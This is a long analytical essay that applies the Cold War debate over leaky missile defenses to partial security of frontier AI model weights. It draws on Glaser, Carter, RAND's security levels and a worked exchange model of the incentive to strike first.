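# Are Imperfect Defenses Destabilizing? The Missile Defense Argument Applied to Partial Protection of Frontier Model Weights

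## What a partial defense is, and the question about model weights

A partial defense, which writers on strategy also call a leaky or imperfect defense, stops some attacks of a given kind and lets others through. The idea got its fullest treatment in the Cold War debate over ballistic missile defense, meaning systems that shoot down nuclear missiles or their warheads in flight. Few specialists expected such a system to stop every warhead, so much of the debate was about whether one that stopped some of them was worth having. Critics, notably the political scientist Charles Glaser, argued that a partial defense could be more dangerous than none, because it might tempt its owner to take risks and might alarm the owner's rival.

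A similar worry seems to apply to artificial intelligence. Training one of the most capable ("frontier") AI models produces a very large file of numbers, the model weights, and anyone who copies that file can run the model without training it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), protection of these files varies across the industry and may not hold against sophisticated attackers. Moderate security might then have the same effect as a partial missile defense. The leading developer would count on a lead that a thief could erase, while its rivals would conclude that they were already shut out.

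### Deterrence and the missile shield

No state can reliably stop a large nuclear attack. The attacker's expectation of a devastating reply is its protection. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, wrote that attacking makes no sense, even though the attack would get through, because the attacker perishes too. This deterrence by retaliation depends less on how many weapons a state owns than on how many would survive a surprise attack, a point that Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, pressed on American planners. The Defense Post (2024) quotes him as saying that deterrence means "a capability to strike second". A state's retaliatory capability is the damage it can still inflict after an enemy has hit it first.

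If both sides can retaliate after being attacked, neither gains by striking first, even when war seems near. Strategists call this crisis stability. It breaks down when weapons are vulnerable to attack, since each side then has a reason to fire before it loses them and knows that the other side does too.

A partial missile defense does little against a full attack. In *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, a background paper for the US Congress, the physicist Ashton Carter (1984) put the Soviet arsenal at 8,000 to 10,000 warheads and estimated that 500 half-megaton warheads on American cities would promptly kill half the urban population. A defense that stopped 95 percent of 10,000 warheads would still let 500 through.

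The shield matters more if its owner attacks first. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that each side has 1,000 warheads and one side can intercept 200. If the rival strikes first, 800 warheads arrive. If the shield's owner strikes first and destroys 800 of the rival's warheads on the ground, the rival can fire back only 200, and the shield can stop them all. Carter called this weakened reply "ragged retaliation", in which the victim fires what it has left, perhaps in disorder, at an alerted defense. The shield's owner has gained damage limitation, the ability to reduce the harm of an enemy's nuclear attack by destroying weapons beforehand, intercepting them, or both. Carter also listed reasons to doubt this advantage. A well-prepared victim can retarget its surviving missiles and still mount an efficient strike, and a victim with its own shield might disrupt or deter the first strike.

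The effect of a missile defense depends on what it protects. Defending silos, the hardened underground launchers that hold land-based missiles, preserves a state's ability to retaliate and denies its rival only the chance of a successful first strike, whereas defending cities takes away the rival's ability to retaliate. Jervis called the result a reversal of common sense. Under nuclear deterrence, the weapons that count as offensive are the ones that protect people, because a state that could take its population out of danger could then try to change the status quo. He used this to explain why some arms controllers opposed missile defenses around cities but favored them around missile fields.

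A silo defense can also leak badly and still do its job, but a city defense can tolerate far less leakage. In Carter's example, ten warheads attack ten silos. If the defender only wants to save one silo, it can choose which one at the last moment. The attacker doesn't know which silo will be defended, so it has to send one warhead to each, and one interceptor is enough. If the targets are instead ten cities and the defender wants to save them all, the attacker can send all ten warheads at any one of them, so every city needs ten interceptors, a hundred in all. If the attacker doubles its force, the silo defender needs one more interceptor and the city defender needs another hundred.

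In practice the distinction is less clear. Fred Hoffman, who headed a Pentagon study of missile defense policy, told senators that defenses do not divide neatly into those that protect military targets and those that protect civilians. Warheads aimed at bases also kill people who live nearby, so a system that stops those warheads saves civilians too (testimony in the Heritage Foundation's *Managing the Transition from Nuclear Offense to Strategic Defense*). Carter added that the Soviet Union might interpret the purpose of an American system quite differently from the Americans who built it, and that those Americans might not agree on the purpose themselves.

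Jervis called the general problem the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. He contrasted this with ordinary domestic life, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars. The dilemma is most severe when attacking is easier than defending and when states can't tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. When the two postures look different, a state can protect itself without frightening others, and most of the dilemma goes away.

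### Model weights and the people who might steal them

The weights of an AI model are the values it acquires in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organization RAND (2024), focuses on the weights because they are the product of nearly everything expensive about a model: the computing power, the data and the improvements in method. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (word fragments).

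So a thief skips the costly part and also escapes the developer's control. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, lead author of the RAND study, explained that monitoring users no longer helps once someone runs the model independently, and that a little further training can remove the refusals a developer has built in.

A thief who has the weights still needs chips to run the model, and many more to serve many users or run many copies at once. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, though RAND thought this was harder to keep secret than the weights and could perhaps be inferred from them. Getting the model working also takes some machine learning expertise. Nevo considered all of these requirements minor compared with producing the weights from scratch.

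The thief does not get the organization that made the model and is already training its successor, so a single theft moves a follower forward once but does not let it advance as fast as the leader. Asked whether the next generation soon makes stolen weights worthless, Nevo said that it depends on the use. For someone who wants to do one terrible thing with a model, it hardly matters that a better one exists. It does matter for competition between countries, although even there a theft might put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise be.

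That may change if models start to do much of the research themselves, because a stolen model would then contain some of the missing know-how. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is meant mainly for a laboratory close to fully automated AI research, and it covers research ideas, software and model outputs as well as weights.

RAND defined five levels of protection, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker each is likely to stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

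| Level | What the system can likely stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic efforts by professionals | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations they can mount more than 100 times a year |
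| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that the strongest states put first |

In 2024 RAND judged SL5, the top of the scale, impossible to achieve at that time. Even its definition was cautious, describing a system that could "plausibly be claimed" to stop such operations. Thiergart and colleagues describe the attacker as the equivalent of a thousand experts working for years with up to a billion dollars. Their task force aims to reach SL5 in 2028 or 2029.

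"Moderate" security here means SL3 and SL4. SL1 and SL2 count as little or no protection, because an insider or any competent intelligence service can get past them. SL5 counts as near-complete. The difference between SL3 and SL4 matters when the rival is a state, because SL3 mainly keeps out criminals and disloyal staff, while SL4 also defeats most routine state attacks. These boundaries are uncertain, since some of the experts RAND interviewed thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everybody, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

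"Partial" also means something slightly different for weights than for missiles. A missile shield lets through a fraction of the warheads, and the damage grows with that fraction, whereas a single stolen copy of the weights is a total loss. Weight security therefore resembles the defense of cities, where the defender has to succeed everywhere. RAND also noted that the routes to the weights are largely independent, so excellent network security doesn't protect against an employee who takes a bribe. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo showed how quickly the risk adds up with the example of fifty employees who have full access to the weights, each with a 98 percent chance of not leaking them. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent.

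### Owner's temptation and rival's alarm

The owner's temptation is the claim that a protected party takes more risk because it trusts its protection. In the nuclear version, as Carter described it, a president who expects fewer American deaths may be more willing to go to nuclear war, or may at least seem so, and can therefore press harder in a crisis. Some supporters of strategic defense considered this a benefit.

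The temptation could lead an AI developer and the government behind it to take risks toward the rival, through coercion, threats or escalation, because they think themselves safe. It could also lead them to take risks in development by rushing or neglecting safety work. A company could do either without the other. How confidence would affect development is unclear. A developer's lead is the time a follower would need to match its best system. A developer that believes its lead is long may cut corners to exploit it, or may relax and test more carefully. If the belief is false, the careful developer has less time for testing than it thinks.

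The claim about the rival's alarm is that the rival sees the protection as a bid for advantage and responds as if the worst case were true. It might build up its forces or speed up its own program. It might also take preventive action, such as an attack or sabotage, to stop the leader before the advantage becomes lasting. Thiergart and colleagues assume that states have strong incentives either to acquire AI that can automate research or to keep rivals from having it.

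Both mechanisms depend on what each side believes about the defense. Jervis stressed that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are, and the two sides can hold opposite beliefs about the same shield. Carter expected an owner who knew all the hidden flaws of a missile defense to have little confidence in it, and an enemy planner, when unsure, to assume that it would work. In that case the shield alarms the enemy without tempting its owner. Theft of model weights could do the reverse. According to RAND, most intrusions by the most capable attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them, so a developer may trust its security long after it has failed, while the rival that holds a copy knows it is not shut out.

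Much therefore depends on whether a rival sees weight security as ordinary protection against theft or as something closer to missile defense. Securing weights threatens nobody directly, but it closes off one way of catching up. A rival that fears what the leader will do with its lead may care more about losing that option than about the leader's innocent purpose in securing the weights.

### Three claims about partial protection

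People who call partial defenses destabilizing can mean at least three things:

1. Partial protection is worse than none.
2. Partial protection is worse than near-complete protection.
3. Passing through the partial stage opens a period of danger.

The first two compare lasting conditions. Suppose we could score the overall risk of disaster under little, partial and near-complete protection. If the scores were 10, 6 and 2, partial protection would be riskier than near-complete protection but still much safer than little protection. If they were 2, 6 and 10, partial protection would be riskier than little protection, and near-complete protection would be riskier still. Partial protection is riskier than both alternatives only if the middle score is the highest, as in 4, 9 and 3.

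Showing that protected parties take more risk is therefore not enough to prove that partial protection is worse than none. The extra risk has to outweigh whatever the protection prevents, and the unprotected condition has dangers of its own. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), adversaries who steal weights could wipe out years of technological advantage and make the race between developers worse. Nor does it help the comparison with near-complete protection to show that a rival fears a leaky shield, since it may fear a tight one more. Carter thought the Soviet Union would almost certainly do whatever it took to defeat a near-perfect American defense, because otherwise it would be at its enemy's mercy. (He was generous about "near-perfect", allowing 100 megatons, roughly 1 percent of the Soviet arsenal, to get through.)

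The claim about passage concerns change over time. Even if every added layer of security lowered the risk, a rival that expected to lose its last chance to steal the weights might act while it still could. That danger would be absent if security stayed at the same moderate level for good. The length of the passage matters too. Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to prepare the slow parts, such as buildings and hardware, years ahead, so that they can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. That would shorten the last step, although a rival might notice the construction.

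The claims also call for different remedies. If partial protection is worse than none, a developer at SL2 has a reason to stay there. If it is only worse than near-complete protection, the developer has a reason to keep strengthening its security. If the problem is the transition to stronger protection, the developer's speed matters, and so does what its rivals know and believe in the meantime.

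## Glaser's argument against missile defenses, and the replies

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced that the United States would look for a way to defend itself against nuclear missiles. The program became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". Reagan said he wanted to protect people and not just missile launchers, and he denied that he was seeking superiority by adding a partial defense to a strong offense (Lakoff and York, *A Shield in Space*, 1989). Specialists then argued about whether a shield that worked would be good to have, and whether the imperfect one that engineers could actually build would be better than nothing.

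Glaser published "Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad" in 1984 and "Do We Want the Missile Defenses We Can Build?" in 1985. Van Evera and Miller (1986) reprinted both in their collection *The Star Wars Controversy*. Glaser published his book *Analyzing Strategic Nuclear Policy* in 1990. He and the physicist Steve Fetter later asked whether the Cold War reasoning still held for a small American missile defense against countries such as North Korea, and then whether it held for China.

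### A shield that works and a shield that leaks

If both superpowers had nearly perfect shields, neither could destroy the other, and peace would no longer rest on mutual threats. The worry is that this might not last, because a small technical improvement, perhaps a secret one, could give one side a large advantage. With 10,000 warheads a side and no defenses, a few hundred more or less make no difference. Now suppose each side has a shield that stops 99.9 percent of those warheads (the numbers are invented), so that ten get through. If one side then develops a better decoy and the other's shield drops to 99 percent, a hundred of the first side's warheads get through, but still only ten of the other's. Both countries would know from the start that this could happen.

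Lakoff and York shared the worry. They called it "a patent fallacy" to think that a technological arms race can have a last move, and they expected even a comprehensive defense to be too vulnerable to countermeasures to inspire much confidence. Although they were critics of SDI, they thought the United States should probably build a shield, despite the difficulties along the way, if research showed a substantial chance that it would be reliable, affordable and almost leakproof. They considered this outcome extremely unlikely. They also wanted the rest of American nuclear policy to stay the same during the decades of construction, because a government that acted as if the shield already worked would be taking a great risk.

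A shield that plainly leaks needs a different argument, because it never offers that kind of safety in the first place. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Fear of the damage that would follow deters a nuclear power from attacking, and a small part of a superpower's arsenal is enough to do that damage.
2. Once the rival has adjusted to a feasible shield, that many warheads still get through.
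3. The shield therefore gives its owner little real protection.
4. The rival can't be sure that the shield is weak, or that it will stay weak, so it reacts anyway.
5. Its reactions cost the owner more security than the shield provides.

The claim that protection would be slight rests on what Glaser and Fetter (2016), in *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, call the logic of the nuclear revolution, citing Jervis as well as Glaser's 1990 book. (MAD, or mutual assured destruction, is the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.) On this view, nuclear weapons are so destructive that most of the traditional reasons for attacking an enemy's forces disappear. In his book, Glaser criticized Cold War analysts who wanted the United States to pursue whatever damage limitation it could get, even if the Soviet Union could still destroy American society.

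"Some protection" against thousands of warheads makes little difference, because a shield has to stop nearly all of them to prevent catastrophic damage. In the early 1960s Defense Secretary Robert McNamara defined assured destruction as the ability to kill 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. American analysts calculated that this would take 200 one-megaton warheads, but they had counted mainly blast and left out fire. Later estimates that included firestorms found that about 70 such warheads could kill a fifth of the Soviet population, and that 40 could kill a fifth of the American population.

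A rival may respond even to a shield that offers little protection, partly because the shield works much better against what is left after a first strike than against a full attack, as Carter had explained. Fetter (1994) wrote in *Strategic Defenses* that if a limited defense even seems able to nullify an opponent's deterrent under some circumstances, it may slow or reverse cuts in nuclear arsenals and so make its owner less secure. A rival may fear a partial shield largely as a step toward a better one. Glaser and Fetter (2001), in *National Missile Defense and the Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, thought that Russia would worry less about a small first deployment than about the larger ones it expected to follow.

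These arguments do not show that a partial defense is more dangerous than both no defense and a near-complete one. If the argument about partial defenses is right, they are worse than none. If the argument about near-complete defenses is also right, those may be worse than none too, and it is not yet settled which of the two is more dangerous. Anyone who claims that the danger is greatest with a partial defense has to agree with Glaser about partial defenses and with Lakoff and York about near-complete ones.

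### Arms races, first strikes and suspicion

Critics of SDI expected it to fuel the arms race, and much of their argument was about cost. If an extra warhead costs less than the interceptors needed to stop it, the attacker can always offset new defenses by buying more warheads. Paul Nitze, an adviser to Reagan, turned this into a test that required a defense to be able to survive an attack on itself and to cost less to expand than the weapons needed to overcome it. According to Lakoff and York, most analysts thought it very unlikely that any system would pass, though ground-based defenses of hardened targets such as silos might be an exception. In the panel debate *"Star Wars": The Politics of Defense* (1986), one speaker warned that each side would keep adding weapons to stop the other's defenses from becoming effective, and that arms control negotiators would have nothing left to agree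 on.

John Pike, a specialist in space policy at the Federation of American Scientists, raised a separate danger in the same debate. He said that if both sides had leaky defenses, whichever struck first could significantly limit the damage from retaliation. Another panelist, Lionel Abel, did not see why. He argued that two countries that are equal without defenses would surely still be equal if both had the same leaky defenses.

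Two identical shields can give each side a reason to strike first if they work badly against a full attack but well against a weak reply. The side that strikes first launches its missiles in good order, while the victim can manage only what Carter called ragged retaliation. This applies more to shields over cities than to shields over missile fields, since those preserve the victim's ability to retaliate.

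The physicist George Chapline told the panel that he knew of no rigorous argument that an imperfect defense on one side alone would increase the danger. Pike's mechanism is sound, but it doesn't establish how strong the incentive to strike first is. That depends on how many weapons survive the first strike, how many of those the defense can stop, and how a leader weighs a terrible war now against the chance of no war at all.

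The political objection is independent of warhead counts. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, argued that strategy analysts often overlook how a military policy affects the adversary's basic goals and its view of the defender's resolve, and recommend the wrong policies as a result. He drew on two familiar models of conflict. In the spiral model, states that mainly want security see each other's weapons as signs of aggression and grow increasingly afraid. In the deterrence model, the adversary wants to expand, and restraint encourages it. A missile defense that alarms an adversary seeking security might discourage one seeking to expand. Its political effect therefore depends on which kind of adversary the defender faces, and the defender may not know.

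All of these objections are weaker when the defense is against a small state. Glaser and Fetter wrote in 2001 that if American missile defense concerned only "rogue states" (a term they used reluctantly, chiefly for North Korea, Iran and Iraq), it would be a "normal" national security issue, judged by whether the system worked and whether the insurance was worth the price. A poor country with a handful of missiles can't easily outbuild the United States, nor could it disarm the United States in a first strike. Its relations with Washington are already so bad that missile defense can't make them much worse.

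The argument about costs holds up best. A small state doesn't need to build more missiles to counter interceptors if it can use balloons. The planned American interceptors were to hit warheads in space, where light and heavy objects follow the same path, so an attacker could release many balloons and hide the warhead inside one. Glaser and Fetter believed that any country able to build a nuclear-armed intercontinental missile could also do this, though they acknowledged that the point was controversial.

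They thought the American plan was more than a normal issue because it would inevitably affect Russia and China, and both would be paying attention. China had only about 20 missiles that could reach the United States, and the Clinton administration planned to start with 100 interceptors in Alaska and eventually have 250 at two sites. Some supporters of missile defense openly wanted it to work against China, and possibly Russia, as well. The old objections therefore applied again because of how these countries would react, even though they were not the official target.

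### What a limited shield does for its owner

Supporters of the Clinton plan, and of the larger one that George W. Bush favored, hoped that missile defense would give the United States more freedom in foreign policy. Without it, a small state with a nuclear missile might deter the United States from defending a neighbor or removing a dictator. Glaser and Fetter argued that even an effective limited defense would restore little of that freedom, because nobody could be certain that it would work and American leaders would still fear for their cities.

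Suppose an enemy has five missiles and the shield has an 80 percent chance of stopping each, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent. If the shield has a 95 percent chance of stopping each missile, the chance that one gets through is still about 23 percent. A simple nuclear warhead could kill tens of thousands of people in a large American city, so a president who had decided against a war for fear of those missiles would probably decide against it even with the shield. A president also would not know the odds this precisely. When Glaser and Fetter wrote, interceptors of this kind had hit their targets in space in five of twenty-one attempts in carefully controlled tests.

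This counts against a simple version of the owner's temptation. If a single leak would be a catastrophe, an owner who knows that the shield leaks should behave much as it would without the shield. The temptation requires a further condition, such as leaders who overrate the system or stakes so high that a modest reduction in risk tips the decision. It is quite possible that leaders would overrate it. Glaser and Fetter expected that the United States might well deploy even an ineffective system, because both parties had built up so much support for it.

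James Lindsay and Michael O'Hanlon, who supported a limited shield, replied in an exchange of letters in 2002. According to its abstract, *Limited National and Allied Missile Defense* argues that Glaser and Fetter underrated the chance that deterrence fails, the coercive value of a shield, and the difficulty of destroying enemy missiles before launch. Lindsay and O'Hanlon pointed out that a small state's missiles can serve a political purpose just by existing. A shield might take away some of their political value, even if nobody ever fired a missile.

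This reply is awkward for defenders of missile shields because coercive value and the owner's temptation are the same effect. A shield lets its owner press harder, or resist pressure better, in a confrontation. If Lindsay and O'Hanlon are right that a limited shield changes what the United States can do in a crisis, then Glaser and Fetter have underestimated both its benefits and one of its dangers. Whether the change is welcome depends on how the owner uses it, for example to defend a threatened ally or to start a war it could have avoided.

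The letter's argument that deterrence can fail creates a further problem. In the text posted by Brookings (2016), Lindsay and O'Hanlon imagined Saddam Hussein with nuclear missiles while a foreign army was marching on Baghdad. McGeorge Bundy, once President Kennedy's national security adviser, had said that no government would use nuclear weapons over "a less than mortal question". For Saddam the question would have been mortal, and he might well have fired all his missiles in a last attempt to stop the invasion. That is a good reason to want a missile defense in case an invasion happens, but a poor reason to feel freer to invade, since invading would create the situation in which threats of retaliation stop working and only the imperfect defense is left.

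Glaser and Fetter had allowed for some of this. They thought America's overwhelming conventional and nuclear power would probably, though not certainly, deter rogue states, and that a working missile defense might then reduce the damage if deterrence failed. They did not consider this insurance absurdly expensive at $60 billion, less than 2 percent of the defense budget during the years of deployment. They objected mainly that the reactions of Russia and China would do far more harm than the insurance was worth, unless the United States worked hard to reassure them. Lindsay and O'Hanlon largely agreed on this point, accepting that missile defenses could do more harm than good if Russia and China were not reassured.

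### The claim that uncertainty deters

Supporters of SDI also argued that a leaky shield would be useful because it would make the result of a first strike hard to predict. An attacker who plans to destroy the other side's missiles on the ground needs to know that the plan will work. Lakoff and York accepted this reasoning in principle. Without defenses, an attacker who knows where the command posts are can calculate how many warheads will destroy them all. If a shield stops some warheads, and the attacker doesn't know which, the attacker must send many more and still can't be confident of success. Since even a small surviving force could ruin the attacker's cities, this doubt should strengthen deterrence.

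So a partial defense can be better than none, for reasons that a critic of SDI accepts. But the argument supports only shields that protect the means of retaliation, not shields that cover cities while the owner keeps a large force able to strike first. Lakoff and York also pointed out that a state can protect its means of retaliation in other ways, such as putting its missiles on mobile launchers, dispersing them, or protecting its command posts better. They thought these were the most promising steps for the near future, and that active defenses should generally have to be cheaper than the alternatives to be worth building.

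A partial defense leaves a Soviet planner unsure both whether his first strike would succeed and whether his retaliation would get through. The first doubt makes him cautious, but the second gives him a reason to build more missiles or to fire sooner in a crisis. Supporters of partial defenses tend to talk about the first doubt, and critics about the second.

The claim is weaker against a small state. Glaser and Fetter said that a limited shield would not strengthen deterrence of a rogue attack. A dictator who expects the United States to destroy him after any nuclear strike already has a reason to hold back, and doubt about whether his missile would arrive adds little. If he expects to die anyway, that doubt doesn't deter him either, because he loses nothing by trying.

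A more radical reply rejects the idea that mutual vulnerability keeps the peace. Keith Payne, a longtime supporter of missile defense, complained in a 2022 National Institute for Public Policy paper that the American debate treats the US population's exposure to Chinese missiles as "stabilizing and good". He wrote that such a policy presumes all rational leaders will be extremely cautious when both sides are vulnerable. If some would not be, the survival of a country without missile defenses depends on the character of foreign leaders.

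The same institute has since applied this view to Golden Dome, President Trump's plan for a missile shield over the United States. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) calls the word "destabilizing" a dated Cold War notion and argues that the shield should protect Americans against nuclear attack and nuclear coercion by Russia and China. It also denies that the United States is in an arms race with them, arguing that the country has not modernized its nuclear forces for decades.

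Payne's objection is serious because deterrence depends on judgments about leaders that nobody can test. But it doesn't justify a partial shield. If foreign rulers are less cautious than deterrence theorists assume, they may also be less cautious when they see their own deterrent threatened. And America's past restraint in modernizing its weapons is weak evidence of how Russia and China would respond to a shield meant to stop their missiles. Glaser and Fetter had advised against a full-scale defense aimed at either country because it probably wouldn't work and the political damage would be large.

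### The United States and China

By 2016 the feasibility question looked different because China had about 45 missiles that could reach American cities, whereas the Soviet arsenal had grown to more than 10,000 strategic warheads. American missiles had also become more accurate, and American defenses had matured. Glaser and Fetter conceded that what had been virtually impossible against the Soviet Union was "not clearly out of reach" against China. By McNamara's old standard, American forces could already reduce Chinese retaliation to below the level of assured destruction.

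They were not sure that McNamara's standard was the right one. He had chosen it to show that damage limitation was hopeless, so a very high threshold did not weaken his argument. If even that level of destruction was unavoidable, so was any lower one. Someone who argues that damage limitation is possible has to decide how much better the outcome must be to count. Reducing deaths from sixty million to ten million would be a real improvement, but it would hardly make a president willing to fight.

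Glaser and Fetter considered whether damage limitation might help the United States suffer less in an all-out war, deter attacks on itself and its Asian allies more convincingly, bargain from a stronger position in a crisis, and reassure those allies enough to keep them from building their own nuclear weapons. They found the benefits small. The United States and its allies, especially Japan, should be able to keep China from winning a major conventional war, and the risk of such a war turning nuclear would help to deter China anyway. A large damage-limiting capability would therefore add little, and a modest one even less.

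The dangers come partly from timing. Missiles are easier to destroy at known locations than after they disperse, and each one destroyed on the ground leaves one fewer to intercept. An American president who thinks war with China is likely therefore has a reason to attack early to limit damage. Anticipating this, Chinese leaders might hurry to disperse their missiles or loosen control over them, or they might use a few nuclear weapons early in the hope of stopping the war before they lost the rest. Glaser and Fetter warned of this kind of deliberate limited escalation, and of accidental, unauthorized and inadvertent attacks.

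Even a frightened president may escalate, because his ability to limit the damage will shrink if he waits, so this risk does not depend on overconfidence. However, Glaser and Fetter were assessing a package that included both missile defense and attacks on Chinese forces and command systems. Missile defense without the means to strike first would create much less of this pressure to escalate.

To keep its ability to limit damage, the United States would have to go on undermining China's efforts to make its nuclear forces survivable, even in peacetime. Glaser and Fetter expected this to reinforce China's belief that the United States is determined to dominate East Asia, strain relations, and make a serious crisis more likely. Chinese experts also reacted with distrust when the United States didn't say in its 2010 nuclear review whether it accepted being vulnerable to Chinese retaliation.

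In a published 2017 exchange, Brendan Green and Austin Long disputed Glaser and Fetter's view of feasibility, and Matthew Kroenig disputed their view of the bargaining benefits. Glaser and Fetter's article had already made some concessions on feasibility, citing Long and Green's earlier finding that American efforts against Soviet forces were more varied, and potentially more effective, than most people realize. Still, Glaser and Fetter thought that Chinese mobile missiles could in time eliminate the American advantage, depending on how China operated them and whether the United States learned to track them reliably.

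Kroenig's objection matters more to their conclusion, because they said they gave more weight to the small value of damage limitation than to the technical difficulties. If nuclear advantage does win crises, the benefits they dismissed could be large. But expecting to win crises would also tempt the owner of the defenses to accept more of them, as would the coercive value that Lindsay and O'Hanlon claimed.

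### How to reassure a rival

Much of the harm in this argument comes from the rival's reaction, so Glaser and Fetter spent much of their 2001 article on ways to soften it. They favored a shield that physically could not threaten Russia. Interceptors based on land or on ships near North Korea could hit a missile during its boost phase, the few minutes when its engines are burning, but could not reach missiles launched from deep inside Russia or China. They would also destroy the missile before it could release decoys, which made this system more effective as well as more reassuring. Russia could even provide bases near Vladivostok and share in the protection.

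The authors also proposed arms control agreements that limit offensive and defensive weapons together, cuts in the American forces best suited to destroying Russian missiles, and steps to ensure that Russia would have the time and means to respond if the United States suddenly expanded its shield. The last proposal addresses the fear that a small system will grow into a larger one. They thought these measures could, in theory, greatly reduce Russia's concerns or even remove them.

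China was harder to reassure because it started with only 20 missiles. Even a modest shield could matter to a force that small, and no plausible limit on interceptors would change that. The main remedy was for American leaders to expect and accept a Chinese buildup, then persuade the public that China was restoring its deterrent and not preparing for aggression. Glaser and Fetter doubted that the United States would manage this. They expected all three governments to exaggerate the threat from the others' policies.

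Golden Dome, as its supporters at the National Institute for Public Policy describe it, is meant to stop Russian and Chinese missiles. That rules out the most promising of these measures, which is to reassure Russia and China by building a shield that can't reach their missiles. The remaining options are to limit the shield's size by agreement or to let Russia and China build enough missiles to get through it. A government that has promised its citizens protection will find either option hard to justify to them.

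## What mathematical models say about leaky shields

Analysts can check the arithmetic behind Pike's claim that leaky shields favor whoever strikes first by using an exchange model, which calculates what happens when two nuclear powers fire at each other. The model starts with each side's weapons, works out how many would survive a first strike and get past any defenses, and converts the number that arrive into damage. The analyst runs it twice for each country, once with that country striking first and once with its rival doing so. The incentive to strike is how much worse the country fares by waiting than by going first. If the difference is close to zero, even a leader who is sure war is coming gains almost nothing by starting it.

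RAND analysts did much of this work in the late 1980s. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) found no undue instability in the American and Soviet offensive forces of the time. They also found that simply cutting both arsenals would do little for stability and might reduce it, because the types of weapons and how they are based matter more than the totals.

### A worked example

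In the earlier invented case, two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and a first strike destroys 80 percent of the other side's. This time both also have a shield over their cities that stops up to K warheads. If n warheads get through, the damage is 1 − exp(−n/100), on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (total destruction). The first 100 warheads do 0.63 of all possible damage, the first 300 do 0.95, and the next 700 add only about 0.05.

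A country that waits faces all 1,000 of its rival's warheads, and 1,000 − K get through. If it strikes first, it faces only the 200 that survive its attack, and 200 − K get through, or none if K is 200 or more.

| Warheads each shield stops (K) | Cost of waiting | Cost of going first | Incentive to strike first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 150 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
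| 900 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The incentive to strike first rises until K = 200 and then falls. Up to that point, the shield mainly helps the side that strikes first, because the retaliation it faces is small and falls on the steep part of the damage curve, where each interception prevents a lot of damage. The side that waits faces so many warheads that stopping 150 of them barely reduces the damage. In this range, every 100 extra interceptions multiply the incentive by about 2.7. Beyond K = 200, the first striker gains nothing more from a better shield, so further improvement helps only the side that waits.

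At K = 800 the incentive is still 0.86, and it doesn't return to its starting value of 0.14 until each shield can stop about 985 of the 1,000 warheads. Judged only by this incentive, a partial shield is worse than either no shield or one that stops more than 98 percent of the warheads.

The example overstates the damage a side would suffer by waiting, because a real attacker would aim many of its warheads at missile silos rather than cities. If it aimed only 500 at cities, the incentive would reach zero at K = 500, but the peak at K = 200 would still be 0.95.

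The peak's position depends on how many weapons survive a first strike. If 700 of the 1,000 survive because they are on submarines or mobile launchers, a shield that stops 200 leaves an incentive of less than 0.01, and the peak moves to K = 700. The same arithmetic reproduces Kent and colleagues' finding about arms cuts. With no shields, halving both arsenals to 500 raises the incentive from 0.14 to 0.36, since only 100 warheads would survive to retaliate. If both sides also improve their basing so that half of the smaller force survives, the incentive drops to 0.08.

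### One shield, or shields over silos

If only one country has a shield, its incentive to strike first is the same as in the table, because the damage to its cities depends on its own interceptors and not on its rival's. The unprotected country's incentive stays at 0.14 whatever the value of K, so by this measure a one-sided shield gives that country no new reason to strike first.

A country has more reason to expect an attack when its rival has a leaky shield. Suppose a leader thinks there may be no war unless he starts one. Striking first reduces his expected losses only if the probability of being attacked, multiplied by his losses if he waits and is attacked, exceeds his losses if he strikes first. Without shields, he must be about 86 percent sure that an attack is coming. With a shield that stops 150 warheads, 39 percent is enough. If both countries have such shields, each will strike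 at 39 percent and knows that the other will too, so each side's fear of attack increases the other's. If only one has a shield, the unprotected country must still be 86 percent sure, but its rival's lower threshold makes it easier to become that sure.

Once K reaches 200, the owner's threshold is zero, so in the model any suspicion would justify starting a nuclear war. This is implausible for real leaders, because the model leaves out the moral horror of killing millions of people, the effects of the attack on the rest of the world, and any doubt about whether the attack and the shield would work. *Nuclear Deterrence, Strategic Stability, Missile Defense* (2023), an article in *Russia in Global Affairs*, makes this objection to the usual way of judging missile defenses. It argues that a potential aggressor considers all the bad consequences of striking first, and that this "self-deterrence"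 outweighs even complete confidence in military success. On that view, missile defense has an undeserved reputation as destabilizing because analysts start from a massive exchange. The objection is a good reason not to read the incentive as a forecast, but it doesn't remove the difference between K = 0 and K = 200, because a leader who hates to strike first may still do it if he is convinced that the other side is about to.

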